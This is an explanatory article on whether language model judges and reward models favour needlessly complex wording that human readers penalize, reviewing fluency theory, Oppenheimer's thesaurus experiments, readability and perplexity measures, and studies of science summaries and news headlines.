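# Do language model judges reward complex wording that human readers penalize?

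## What the question asks and how complex wording is measured

Wording is needlessly complex when it is longer, rarer or more technical than a plainer version but adds no meaning. If someone asks about the health benefits of regular exercise, a plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." A needlessly complex answer is that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" and that it also "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization." Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use this pair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to illustrate jargon, one of five features they suspected of swaying automatic graders of text.

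People often think less of a text full of jargon, and less of its author. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer's experiments with needlessly long words. Language models now grade much of the text that developers use to train and rank other language models, and in some studies, these graders reward wording that people mark down or ignore. Whether they do is hard to settle, partly because "complex" and "fluent" can each mean several different things.

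People and language models did nearly the same task. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a research recruitment site. Each participant read a query and two answers, picked the preferred answer or declared a tie, and wrote a short justification. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The language models received the query, both answers and an instruction to judge which response is better, with a tie allowed and a justification afterwards. Neither set of instructions mentions word choice, so any weight given to wording comes from the person or the model.

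Asking which text readers prefer is not quite the same as asking which is better, though, and such small differences can matter. In *From Complexity to Clarity*, Markowitz (2024) gave people simple summaries of scientific papers written by GPT-4 and more complex summaries of the same papers written by the scientists themselves. Readers of the simple summaries rated the author as more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. An experimenter who had asked only about intelligence would have reported that readers favored complexity.

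### Model judges and reward models

A model judge is a general language model, like those behind chatbots, prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) also includes ranking several candidates. The model needs no special training for this, and giving it a new prompt makes it a different judge.

A reward model does need training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual recipe. Developers collect prompts with two answers each, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by people or by an automatic check. They then train a model to give every answer a single number, r, such that

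P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73 percent. A reward model of this type gives no reasons for its score. If the chosen answers in its training data contained more technical terms than the rejected ones, the model can learn to score technical terms higher, even if nobody intended it to. The term "preference model" covers both model judges and reward models.

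The verdicts of language model judges matter because developers use them to rank models and to filter the large text collections that models first learn from. For ranking, a judge compares two models' answers to many queries, and each model's share of wins determines its rank. For filtering, according to *propella-1* (2026), the dominant method since 2024 is to have a large model score a sample of documents for "educational value", train a small classifier to imitate those scores, and discard documents that score below a threshold.

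Such filters respond to style as well as substance. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. The mean score from one widely used filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and scores from the other two filters they tested also rose. They also asked people to score 100 documents by the criteria the large model had followed, and the human scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The gap would probably be smaller in a random sample, because these 100 documents were ones whose scores had changed most after rewriting. The experiment shows that rewriting a document can raise its score, though an encyclopedic style is not the same as needless complexity.

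Preference training, the use with the widest effect, adjusts a model to produce text that people or preference models choose over alternatives. The grader may be a reward model or a prompted judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes as its reference a set-up in which a judge marks an answer true or false on each of several weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The paper also uses the judge to pick the best of several finished answers, which changes what the user reads without changing the model. Training can amplify any quirk of the grader, because the model is scored thousands of times and learns whatever raises its reward. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) makes this point about even small systematic biases in scoring.

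### What makes wording complex

Word length is the easiest kind of complexity to count. Longer words are usually rarer too, as "occupation" is rarer than "job", but some short words are also rare, such as "adze", which most readers would have to look up. Markowitz measured rarity and length separately, using the share of words that appear in a dictionary of everyday English for rarity and a standard readability score for the length of words and sentences.

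Technical terms need their own category because they reflect a paper's topic. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) examined words of three or more syllables in the abstracts of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and separated the field's technical terms from other words. Zheng had to withdraw an earlier finding based on an undivided word list because the list consisted mostly of ordinary machine learning terms, so it measured what a paper was about.

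Sentence structure can make text hard to read even when every word is short and familiar. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, list several constructions that psycholinguists have tied to slower or less certain reading. In long dependencies, the reader has to hold a word in memory until the word it belongs with arrives. Stacked nouns can be misread, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", where "bite" can at first look like a verb. Object relative clauses, such as "the house that the contractors built", also generally take more effort to read than versions like "the house that was built by the contractors", even though the first phrase is two words shorter. A study that treats shorter wording as simpler will get such cases backwards.

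None of these features is needless in itself, since the long or technical word is sometimes the exact one. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientifically trained readers compared summaries from various disciplines with versions that a language model had simplified. They favoured the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But the model had also made the summaries less precise by replacing terms such as "latent variables" and "NP-hard" with general paraphrases. "NP-hard" refers to a defined class of computational problems, a meaning that "very difficult" doesn't convey. The practical test is whether substituting the plainer word changes a claim.

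The exercise pair does not fully pass that test. "Lipolysis" is the breakdown of fat, a mechanism that the plain sentence leaves out, so the jargon version arguably contains slightly more information, though most readers will get nothing from it. Anyone who builds test pairs by adding jargon has to watch for this, because a judge that picks the jargon version may be rewarding the extra content rather than the complex wording.

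### The Fog index on the opening pair

Readability formulas reduce some of this to a number. The businessman Robert Gunning devised the Fog index in 1952 to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs to follow an English text on first reading:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

The rules leave out proper names, familiar jargon and compound words, and they do not count endings such as "-ing" as syllables.

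The plain sentence has nine words, and only "exercise" has three or more syllables. Long words therefore make up 11.1 percent of the sentence, and the index is 0.4 × (9 + 11.1), or about 8, an eighth-grade level. Written as a single sentence without "that it also", the jargon version has 16 words if "systolic/diastolic" counts as two. Eleven of them are long, not counting the abbreviation "BMI", which makes 68.8 percent and an index of 0.4 × (16 + 68.8), or about 34. A score of 17 corresponds to a college graduate. A score of 34 is too high to read as years of schooling, and the formula is meant for passages of around 100 words, so the figure is useful only for comparison. Long words account for almost all of the difference between the two scores, and the extra sentence length adds less than three points.

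The formula can be wrong about which wording is hard to read. It counts "exercise" as a complex word, though children know it. The ambiguous headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" has five words and no complex ones, so its index is 2, which would make it easier to read than almost anything in print.

### Three meanings of "fluency"

Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean how easy something feels to take in, a feeling that then influences a person's other judgments about it. Fluency depends on the reader as much as the text, and an endocrinologist, for example, reads "adipocyte" without effort.

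Researchers in language technology more often use "fluency" to mean grammatical smoothness. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tell their raters that fluent text is grammatical, coherent and natural, and that dense, jargon-heavy prose is fully fluent if it meets that standard. They gave their model judge nearly the same instruction. Under these rules, the jargon sentence about exercise could score five out of five, the same as the plain one. A high fluency score from a model is therefore no evidence that a person would find the text easy to read.

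Some evaluations ask about simplicity separately, but judges may still not score it independently of other qualities. In *DETECT* (2025), an evaluation of simplified German texts, model judges' scores for simplicity and fluency had a correlation of 0.94. Their scores for simplicity and preservation of meaning had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.25 for human raters. The model judges seem to have formed one overall impression of each text and based their separate scores on it.

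The remaining sense is probability under a language model. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability given what came before. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually occurs, so an expected word has low surprisal and an unexpected one has high surprisal. Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a whole text back into a more readable number:

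PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p),

where N is the number of tokens, p is the probability of each token in its context, and the logarithm is the natural one. Take a text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, and they sum to −4.159. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 1.040, and exp(1.040) is about 2.83. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more expected text.

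How probable a word is is related to how easy it feels to read. Earlier work collected in *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) found that surprisal predicts how long people spend reading words in eleven languages, and that reading time rises linearly with surprisal in a large body of English data. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared readability measures against people's eye movements, and surprisal tended to do best.

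As models grow, their surprisal fits human reading times less well, even though large models are where a close fit would be most useful here. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites one explanation, which is that large models predict rare words far better than people do. "Lipolysis" after "adipocyte" may therefore be fairly predictable for a large model but confusing to an ordinary reader. A text can score well on probability and grammatical smoothness and still be unpleasant to read.

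### Four possible findings

Suppose that people and a judge each choose between plain and complex versions of the same texts. The invented percentages below show four patterns that are often conflated under the loose term "bias towards complexity".

| Finding | People choose the complex version | The judge chooses the complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 25% | 25% |
| Inversion | 25% | 70% |
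| Exaggeration | 60% | 85% |
| The judge rewards what people ignore | 50% | 75% |

Agreement between people and the judge has to be measured pair by pair, because their totals can match even when their choices differ. For example, each could pick the complex version in a quarter of the pairs but never in the same pair.

Inversion has the strictest requirement. People must choose the complex version less than half the time and the judge must choose it more than half the time, both by more than chance would explain. With 100 pairs, a share near one half has a margin of error of about ten points either way. On the jargon pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the jargon version 20.9 percent of the time and reward models chose it 47.5 percent of the time. This large gap is worrying for anyone who trains on those rewards, but it isn't an inversion because the reward models' share is below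 one half. They chose nearly evenly between the two versions while people disliked the jargon, a pattern that fits none of the four rows.

A judge exaggerates a human preference for complex wording only if people choose the complex version more than half the time. A researcher who tests only the judge cannot tell exaggeration from inversion, because a judge could pick the complex version 85 percent of the time in either case. The remedies also differ, since exaggeration calls for weakening the judge's preference, while inversion means the judge prefers the wrong version.

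Showing that a judge rewards what people ignore takes the most data, because the study must show that people have no overall preference. It takes roughly 400 pairs to estimate that people choose the complex version half the time, give or take five points, and even then an even split could hide two groups of readers with opposite preferences. Studies that use ratings instead of pairs must likewise show that the feature has no appreciable weight in people's scores. Zheng's study of conference reviews comes close to this pattern. Between 2018 and 2025, the weight of long general words in human reviewers' scores fell from clearly positive to about zero, while their weight in one language model's scores of papers from the same years hardly changed. In 2018 both had rewarded such words, and people had rewarded them more, so the finding can depend on the year in which people judged the papers.

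Only results from people and judges on the same texts can separate these cases. Suppose readers in an old experiment marked down essays full of thesaurus words, while a judge in a new one favoured technical answers from a chatbot. The experiments would differ in the kind of complexity, in how much of it the experimenters added and in what they asked. Any of these differences could produce the contrast, even if people and judges would respond alike to the same texts. The choice of human readers also matters. A panel of physiologists might prefer the jargon version of the exercise answer, even though the person who asked the question would be better off with the plain one.

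## What fluency theory predicts for people and for models

The physiologists and the person asking about exercise might disagree about the jargon answer because it takes them different amounts of effort to read. Fluency theory attributes much of people's dislike of complex wording to that effort. Schwarz et al. (2021) review several decades of experiments and describe how the effort of reading a text affects people's judgments of it.

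How easy a text is to read depends on the text itself, which may have rare words or a poor font, and on the reader, who may be tired or new to the subject. These causes all produce much the same feeling of ease or difficulty, so people tend to attribute it to whatever they are judging at the time. Someone who struggles with "hemodynamic homeostasis" while choosing the better of two answers takes the struggle as a sign that the answer containing it is worse.

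In one experiment, people read a recipe or an exercise routine in either a clear font or a hard-to-read one. The words were identical, but readers of the hard font expected the activity itself to take longer and were less willing to try it.

Judging an argument by how easy it is to follow is often sensible. A text that contradicts itself is harder to follow than a coherent one, so Schwarz (2018) considers ease a useful substitute for a more demanding analysis. But long words can produce the same feeling of difficulty as bad reasoning.

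### Pleasant feelings and learned beliefs

Psychologists have two explanations for why people judge things less favorably when they are harder to process. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) argue in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* that ease is mildly pleasant in itself, and that people mistake this pleasure for a response to what they are judging. Part of the evidence comes from electrodes on people's faces. Pictures that were easier to recognize produced more activity in the muscle used for smiling within three seconds, before anyone had given an opinion.

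A further experiment separated the pleasure of easy recognition from the ease itself. People looked at pictures of common objects while music played, and they liked the pictures more when a related word beforehand made them easier to recognize. Participants who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred the easier pictures. The preference disappeared among those who were told that the music might affect their feelings. Reber and colleagues conclude that people were relying on the pleasant reaction rather than on ease as such. Judging an answer about blood pressure differs from liking a picture, though, because the reader also has an argument to consider.

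In *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, Schwarz (2004) puts more weight on people's beliefs about why something feels difficult. Suppose you try to list six excellent new restaurants in Chicago and get stuck after three. You might conclude that Chicago has few of them, that your memory is poor or that you don't care much about restaurants. Your conclusion depends on what you believe makes remembering hard, and the question you are trying to answer usually determines which belief comes to mind. Schwarz calls such beliefs naive theories.

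The same difficulty can therefore push a judgment in opposite directions. *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) describes an experiment in which people recalled either four neutral childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. The experimenters told some people that trouble remembering childhood meant nothing bad had happened. In this group, those who recalled twelve events described happier childhoods than those who recalled four. Others were told that trouble remembering meant something bad had happened, and in that group those who recalled twelve events described less happy childhoods.

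If ease of reading affects judgments mainly through pleasure, complex wording should lower readers' ratings of an author on almost any favourable quality. If it works mainly through readers' beliefs about what ease means, the effect should depend on which quality they are rating. Markowitz's finding that readers considered writers of simple summaries more trustworthy but less intelligent fits the second explanation better. Beliefs may also explain more than Schwarz supposed. *The Prevalence of Meta-Cognitive Routes to Judgment*, a reply to Schwarz, raises the possibility that they produce some of the favourable attitudes usually attributed to the pleasure of easy reading.

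But researchers can explain any response to a jargon-heavy text afterwards by naming a belief that would have caused it. The childhood experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters gave participants the belief beforehand. Few studies of wording do this, so a penalty for long words is decent evidence for fluency theory, but the lack of a penalty is only weak evidence against it.

### When complex wording should cost nothing, or help

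Fluency theory predicts that readers will stop penalizing difficulty once they blame it on something outside the text. According to Schwarz and co-authors, a hard-to-read font loses its influence when people realize that the font is causing the difficulty. They may even overcorrect. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that readers thought more highly of an author when a printer low on toner had obviously made the essay hard to read.

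Long words don't count as an outside cause, because the author chose them. Reber and colleagues suspected, but had not tested, that people keep relying on a feeling even when it clearly comes from the thing they are judging. If so, noticing the jargon should do little to reduce the penalty. But a reader who thinks "I never did understand biology" attributes the difficulty to an outside cause and may not blame the author.

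Experts find technical terms easier to read than other readers do, so they have less difficulty to blame on the author. They also have their own standards, and Oppenheimer points out that they may take a lack of jargon as a sign that the author doesn't belong to the field. Reber and colleagues describe a similar difference in music, where novices prefer typical chord progressions and trained listeners do not.

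Some readers take difficulty as a sign of depth. *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013), a post on the blog kitchen table math, reproduces the abstract of three studies by Jeff Galak and Leif Nelson, who made text harder to process by manipulating its font and readers' facial expressions. People rated the hard text more highly when they believed its source aimed to inform than when they believed it aimed to entertain. This doesn't show that people rate hard text above easy text, but it is relevant here because most chatbot answers are meant to inform.

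Jargon can also hide a gap in an explanation. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) gave people circular explanations, such as one that explained the light from crushed candy by saying that crushing candy can result in visible light. People found these explanations more satisfying when they included a phrase like "charged leptons collide". They assumed that the technical term supplied a step that they could tell was missing when there was no jargon. Invented terms had the same effect, so readers cannot have been learning much from them. In more complete explanations, replacing plain words with jargon made people less satisfied.

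So whether people prefer complex wording can depend on the quality of the text, even among similar readers. Adding jargon could make people like empty answers more and good answers less. Anyone comparing people with model judges needs to know which kind of answer the test used.

Finally, a reader may want the difficulty. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) cites research that links liking to features that are hard to process. Winkielman and colleagues explain such cases by epistemic goals, meaning what a person wants to know or believe. A traveller looking for a train platform wants a clear answer and doesn't mind which number it is. Someone reading a detective novel wants to stay uncertain for a while, so ease can spoil the book. People also want particular answers, so a clear statement of an unwelcome view may please them less than a murky one, although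 Winkielman and colleagues offer this partly as a prediction for future research.

Most people who ask a chatbot a practical question are more like the traveller than the novel reader, so fluency theory predicts that they will penalize complex wording.

### The case for long words as a signal

Many writers expect complex wording to impress readers. Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4 percent admitted to having used complicated language to make an academic essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer gives several reasons why this could work, including that vocabulary size correlates with intelligence and that, in earlier research, students who used more long words in class assignments also had higher SAT scores and exam grades. A reader who has noticed this pattern could reasonably treat a long word as weak evidence that its author is intelligent.

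Another reason comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect one another to avoid obscurity. A reader who assumes that the author wrote as simply as the subject allows would conclude from a hard text that the ideas are hard. Readers may also want to justify their effort by believing that a difficult text was worth reading.

The correlation is real but doesn't show that the strategy works. It describes which students use long words, and the research behind it didn't measure what readers thought of those students. It also doesn't show what happens when one student changes "use" to "utilize". A thesaurus makes the signal very easy to produce, and a reader who suspects the student used one has good reason to ignore the signal.

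The prediction from Grice's reasoning depends on whether readers see one version of a text or both. Readers who see only the complex version can assume that the subject required complex wording, but those who also see the plain version can tell that it didn't. Side-by-side comparison should also strengthen the effect of fluency, since Schwarz and co-authors report that fluency has more influence when it changes from one item to the next. Both arguments imply a larger penalty for complex wording in paired comparisons than in ratings of single texts. Studies that use different methods could therefore get different results even if their readers had the same tastes.

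### Carrying the theory over to a model

In fluency theory, human readers penalize complex wording because they find it hard to read and blame the author. This explanation does not obviously apply to language models, which are not known to feel effort and do roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether it is common or rare.

That doesn't quite rule out an effect of fluency. Winkielman and colleagues allow that ease can influence people's judgments without their feeling it, and they describe computer simulations that treat fluency as the degree to which an input matches patterns learned earlier. The probability that a language model assigns to a text is closely related to that match. But in people a good match brings a pleasant reaction or calls up a belief about the author, and we shouldn't assume that either happens in a model. Any preference a judge has about wording must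 come from its training, and it could favor simple or complex wording depending on how the judge acquired it.

#### A judge that reproduces readers' labels

If people find complex wording tiresome, their labels should favor plain wording, and so should a judge that reproduces those labels. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that ease of reading affects how people rate model output, and that raters can mistake it for truth or usefulness. Their position paper draws on general psychology, so it makes the premise plausible but does not measure how jargon affects labels.

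Careless labelling would weaken the measured preference for simpler wording but wouldn't reverse it. Suppose readers truly favour the complex version in 20 percent of pairs, and a quarter of all labels are accidentally flipped. The complex version then wins 35 percent of the labels (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80). Even if half the labels were flipped, it would win only 50 percent. Some weakening is likely, since Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which 65 percent of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again shortly afterwards.

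When people label ordinary answers, which differ in more than wording, the answer with more jargon may also be more complete, and readers may choose it despite the jargon. A reward model trained on those labels can then learn to favor jargon even though none of those readers did. A judge should therefore respond to complex wording in the same direction as its readers when it reproduces the choices they would make between versions that differ only in wording.

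If a judge preferred the more complex wording in matched pairs where readers preferred the simpler one, that would count against this account, most clearly if the judge had been trained on the same readers' choices between similar pairs. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were nearly indifferent to jargon that people disliked. Heavy noise in the training labels could explain that result, but faithful copying of people's preferences could not.

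#### A judge that favours probable text

A judge might instead favour whichever wording it assigns the higher probability, and so prefer the complex version only where that version is more probable. "Utilize" is usually less probable than "use", so the judge should score it lower. In a paper on metabolism, "adipocyte" may be more probable than "fat cell", so the judge should prefer the technical term there. Its preferences would resemble an expert reader's in every field well covered by its training data, even when the person asking the question is a beginner.

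Longer wording can make a text more probable per token but less probable as a whole. For example, ten tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats have a perplexity of about 20. Adding a five-token stock phrase with an average surprisal of 1 nat lowers the overall average to 35/15, or about 2.33, and the perplexity to about 10, but it raises total surprisal from 30 to 35. A judge that tracked the average would reward the padding, while one that tracked the total would penalize it, so a researcher has to say in advance which quantity is supposed to matter.

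A judge that regularly chose the complex version, despite assigning it a lower probability than the simple version on the researcher's chosen measure, would be evidence against this prediction.

#### A judge that learned that good texts are complex

The remaining possibility, which is close to the signalling argument, is that a model learns to associate complex wording with quality. Much of the careful writing it learns from, such as textbooks and journal articles, uses long and technical words. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of good texts and 30 percent of poor ones are complex, and that good and poor texts are equally common. A complex text then has a 67 percent chance of being good (60/90), and a plain one has a 36 percent chance (40/110). If a judge relies on this pattern alone, an author can raise its estimate of the chance that a plain text is good from 36 to 67 percent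 by rewriting the text in longer words, without adding any ideas.

A judge that could assess the ideas directly would have much less use for the pattern. The reward for needless complexity should therefore be largest where the substance is hardest for the judge to check, and small where the judge can easily verify the answer, as in arithmetic. It should also shrink or reverse in kinds of writing where the best examples are plain, such as safety instructions. This explanation would be doubtful if the judge chose the plain version in fields where good texts are usually complex, or if it favored complexity just as strongly when it could verify the answer.

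One judge could have all of these tendencies, since a reward model commonly starts out as a language model already trained on a great deal of text. Testing judges on thesaurus words that fit their sentences badly would help to tell the tendencies apart, because such words are complex but improbable. A judge that favours probable text should penalize them, while one that has learned to associate long words with good writing should reward them. A judge that reproduces readers' labels should treat them as those readers do.

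## Experiments and field studies with human readers

Oppenheimer tested how human readers respond to badly fitting thesaurus words. The test used excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature, some much better than others. For the most complex version of each excerpt, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest suitable synonym in the Microsoft Word thesaurus. For example, "know literature well" became "recognize literature satisfactorily". For a middle version, Oppenheimer replaced only every third eligible word.

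Seventy-one Stanford undergraduates each read one version of one excerpt. They decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 7. Confidence counted as positive for an admission and negative for a rejection, which gave each reader a score between −7 and 7. The average score was 0.67 for the original wording, −0.17 for the middle version and −2.1 for the most complex one. Readers also found the text harder to understand as the words got longer.

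### Separating long words from bad writing

These readers may have been penalizing bad writing rather than complex wording. "Recognize" is not what the applicant meant by "know", and another applicant's sentence became the ungrammatical "I anticipate to go through a corresponding development". Oppenheimer saw this problem and ran two more experiments to avoid it.

One of Oppenheimer's experiments used two published English translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Two independent raters had judged one translation considerably more complex than the other. Thirty-nine students each read one translation and rated the author's intelligence out of 7. Half were told that the author was Descartes, and they gave him 6.5 for the simpler translation and 5.6 for the complex one. The students who weren't told gave 4.7 and 4.0. Knowing the author was Descartes raised the ratings but did not remove the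 penalty for complexity. However, the complex translation contains clumsy phrases such as "against what were to be cautioned", and Oppenheimer concedes that its translator may just have been less skilled.

The more convincing experiment reversed the thesaurus procedure. From 25 sociology dissertation abstracts, Oppenheimer chose the one with the highest share of long words and replaced each word of nine or more letters with its second-shortest synonym. "Dissertation" became "thesis", and "institutional development" became "societal advance". The 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 when they read the simplified version and 4.26 when they read the original. This is the opposite of what we would expect if mechanical substitution spoiled a text.

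Oppenheimer's other two experiments changed only the look of the page. Fifty-one students read an admission essay in either an ordinary font or an ornate italic one, and rated the applicant's intelligence at 4.50 with the ordinary font and 4.04 with the italic one. Another 27 read an essay printed either normally or with low toner, and this time the harder text did better. Readers of the faint copy rated the applicant's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for the normal copy, and they leaned towards admission, while readers of the normal copy leaned towards rejection.

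Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers of the low-toner text blamed the printer and then overcorrected. But readers of the ornate font also had something other than the applicant to blame. Oppenheimer had printed the instructions in the same font so that students would attribute it to the experimenter, and the five students interviewed afterwards had done so, so these readers should have discounted the difficulty too. Oppenheimer suggests that low toner is a more obvious cause, but doesn't say how obvious a cause has to be for readers to discount it. Until someone can specify that in advance, fluency theory can explain either result.

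### How strong Oppenheimer's results are

Oppenheimer reports that all five effects are statistically significant, meaning that p, the probability of a difference at least this large if the manipulation had no effect, is below 0.05. The published test statistics are weaker evidence than this suggests. The p-values below come from two-tailed tests, which allow for a difference in either direction.

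| What Oppenheimer changed | Readers | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| Thesaurus words in admission essays | 71 | 0.09 |
| Translation of Descartes | 39 | 0.06 |
| Long words in a dissertation abstract | 85 | 0.05 |
| Font | 51 | 0.10 |
| Toner (intelligence rating) | 27 | 0.01 |

The thesaurus result contains an error. Oppenheimer compared the three versions with an F test, which sets the differences between groups against the variation within them, and reported F(2, 70) = 2.46 with p below 0.05. With these sample sizes, F has to exceed about 3.13 for p to fall below 0.05. The Descartes result has the same problem, since its F was 3.65 and the threshold was about 4.09. For the font result, Oppenheimer used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. That is defensible when nobody expects the opposite result, but Oppenheimer's paper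 opens with several reasons why difficult text might impress readers.

The main finding survives this better than one might expect, because an F test ignores the order of the groups, while the theory predicts that scores fall steadily as the wording gets more complex. Oppenheimer also reports a correlation of −0.24 between complexity and admission scores, which tests for such a decline and gives a p-value of about 0.04. If wording made no difference in this experiment or in the Descartes and dissertation experiments, the probability of getting results this consistent by chance would be below one in a thousand. That calculation assumes that no failed experiments went unpublished, and three results this close to the usual significance threshold give some reason to doubt this.

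The size of the penalty is much less certain than its direction. In the dissertation experiment the two groups differed by 0.44 standard deviations, but with 85 readers the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.87. Only the thesaurus experiment used more than one text, so the results of the others might partly reflect the particular passage used. The thesaurus experiment had about four readers for each of its 18 combinations of essay and version, far too few to detect a difference in the penalty between good and bad essays, although Oppenheimer concludes that it applied to both alike.

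The evidence that difficulty caused the penalty is weaker still. Oppenheimer checked whether the correlation between complexity and ratings shrank after controlling for how hard readers had found the text. In the thesaurus experiment it shrank from −0.24 to −0.14, and a test of this indirect effect was significant. The same test was not significant for the other two wording experiments, and in the dissertation experiment the correlation barely changed, from −0.213 to −0.196. Readers also rated the difficulty after judging the author, so someone who had just rejected an applicant might well have been more willing to call the essay hard to follow.

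Oppenheimer doubts that the results apply to everyone. Stanford students are well educated and may have understood the text despite its long words, which other readers might not manage.

### Science summaries and the author's intelligence

Later studies tested more readers on a wider range of texts, and one of them, by Markowitz, contradicts Oppenheimer on how intelligent a writer seems. When a science summary was simple, Markowitz's readers found its author more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent.

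Markowitz gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 800 papers from the journal *PNAS*, along with the journal's instructions for writing a summary for non-specialists. Everyday words made up 75.5 percent of GPT-4's summaries and 69.8 percent of those the papers' authors wrote. For the first reading experiment, Markowitz used the five pairs of summaries with the largest gap in everyday words, and each of 274 participants judged three summaries. Participants rated GPT-4's summaries about 1.5 points clearer on a 7-point scale.

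A follow-up with 250 new participants and 20 pairs of summaries only partly confirmed these readers' opinions of the authors. The simple summaries still made their authors seem less intelligent, but the advantage in trustworthiness was no longer significant and the advantage in credibility was marginal. Markowitz suggests that the wording differed less across the larger set of pairs, or that simplicity helps in some sciences more than others. Readers understood the simple versions better, judging by the accuracy of their accounts of the research. Two language models scored these accounts without information about which version each person had read.

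Markowitz's findings may differ from Oppenheimer's because Oppenheimer studied needless complexity. Oppenheimer's dissertation pair kept nearly the same content and changed the words, whereas GPT-4 and the scientists wrote separate summaries. If a scientist's summary named a mechanism that GPT-4 left out, a reader could reasonably conclude that its author knew more. Readers may also believe that difficult science takes a clever person, and so treat hard wording as a sign of intelligence even when it adds nothing. Markowitz's experiments can't separate these explanations, so they don't show that adding long words to a finished summary could make its author look more intelligent.

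Defining technical terms does not seem to solve the problem. *Don't dumb it down*, by Shulman and Bullock (2020), describes experiments in which jargon made people more likely to disregard or resist scientific information even when the text explained the terms. In one of these, according to the website WeRepSTEM, 650 adults read three paragraphs on scientific topics, half of them in versions without jargon. The communication researcher Hillary Shulman thinks specialized words make readers feel the message isn't meant for them, and that a definition comes too late to change this. Definitions also make the text longer, so readers can learn what a term means and still not find the text easier to read.

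### News headlines

These studies all asked people for their opinions, but clicks on news headlines show what readers choose without being asked. News sites often write several headlines for one story, show them to different visitors at random, and keep the one that attracts the most clicks. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed 7,371 such tests from *The Washington Post* and 22,664 from Upworthy, a site known for uplifting stories. They scored each headline's simplicity using its share of everyday words, readability, formality and length.

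Simpler headlines attracted slightly more clicks on both sites. Within each test, the researchers compared the simplest headline with the most complex. The correlation between the gap in simplicity and the gap in clicks was 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in the click gap at the *Post* and 0.05 percent at Upworthy. Shulman and colleagues point out that small effects matter at this scale. With 70 million monthly visitors reading three stories each, a rise in the click rate from 2.0 to 2.1 percent would bring more than 200,000 extra readings. That gain matters to an editor, but an effect this small is very weak evidence of what any one reader prefers.

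The direction of the Upworthy result depends somewhat on how readability is measured. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, studied 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive and had predicted that the harder headlines would win. They found no significant effect of readability. Their estimate implies that the easier of two otherwise similar headlines wins about 50.5 percent of the time, while a headline with a negative word such as "wrong" or "awful" beats one without about 54.5 percent of the time. They measured readability only by the length of words and sentences, so the advantage Shulman and colleagues found may come more from familiar words and an informal style. Longer headlines did better at Upworthy in both analyses, perhaps because they told visitors more about the story.

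The effect was much larger when the researchers controlled the wording. Shulman and colleagues showed 524 online participants a set of ten headlines and asked which one they would read. Each set mixed control headlines with test headlines, which were worded simply for some participants and in a complex way for others. About 69 percent of participants who saw the simple versions chose a test headline, compared with 44 percent of those who saw the complex versions. Minutes later, the group that saw the simple versions was also better at recognizing phrases from the headlines, which suggests that people had paid less attention to the complex ones.

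To test professional writers, the researchers gave the same task to 249 people who had signed up for a webinar on effective writing, nearly half of them current or former journalists. Unlike the general public, these readers showed no preference for simple headlines and remembered simple and complex ones equally well. They also remembered more overall. When asked to pick the winner in six pairs of real *Post* headlines, they got 3.09 right on average, where guessing would give 3.

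Shulman and colleagues acknowledge that the journalists may have tried harder because the task reflected on their profession, but that would not explain why they failed to guess what the public clicked on. A company that hires professional writers to rate text could miss that its ordinary users would penalize complex wording.

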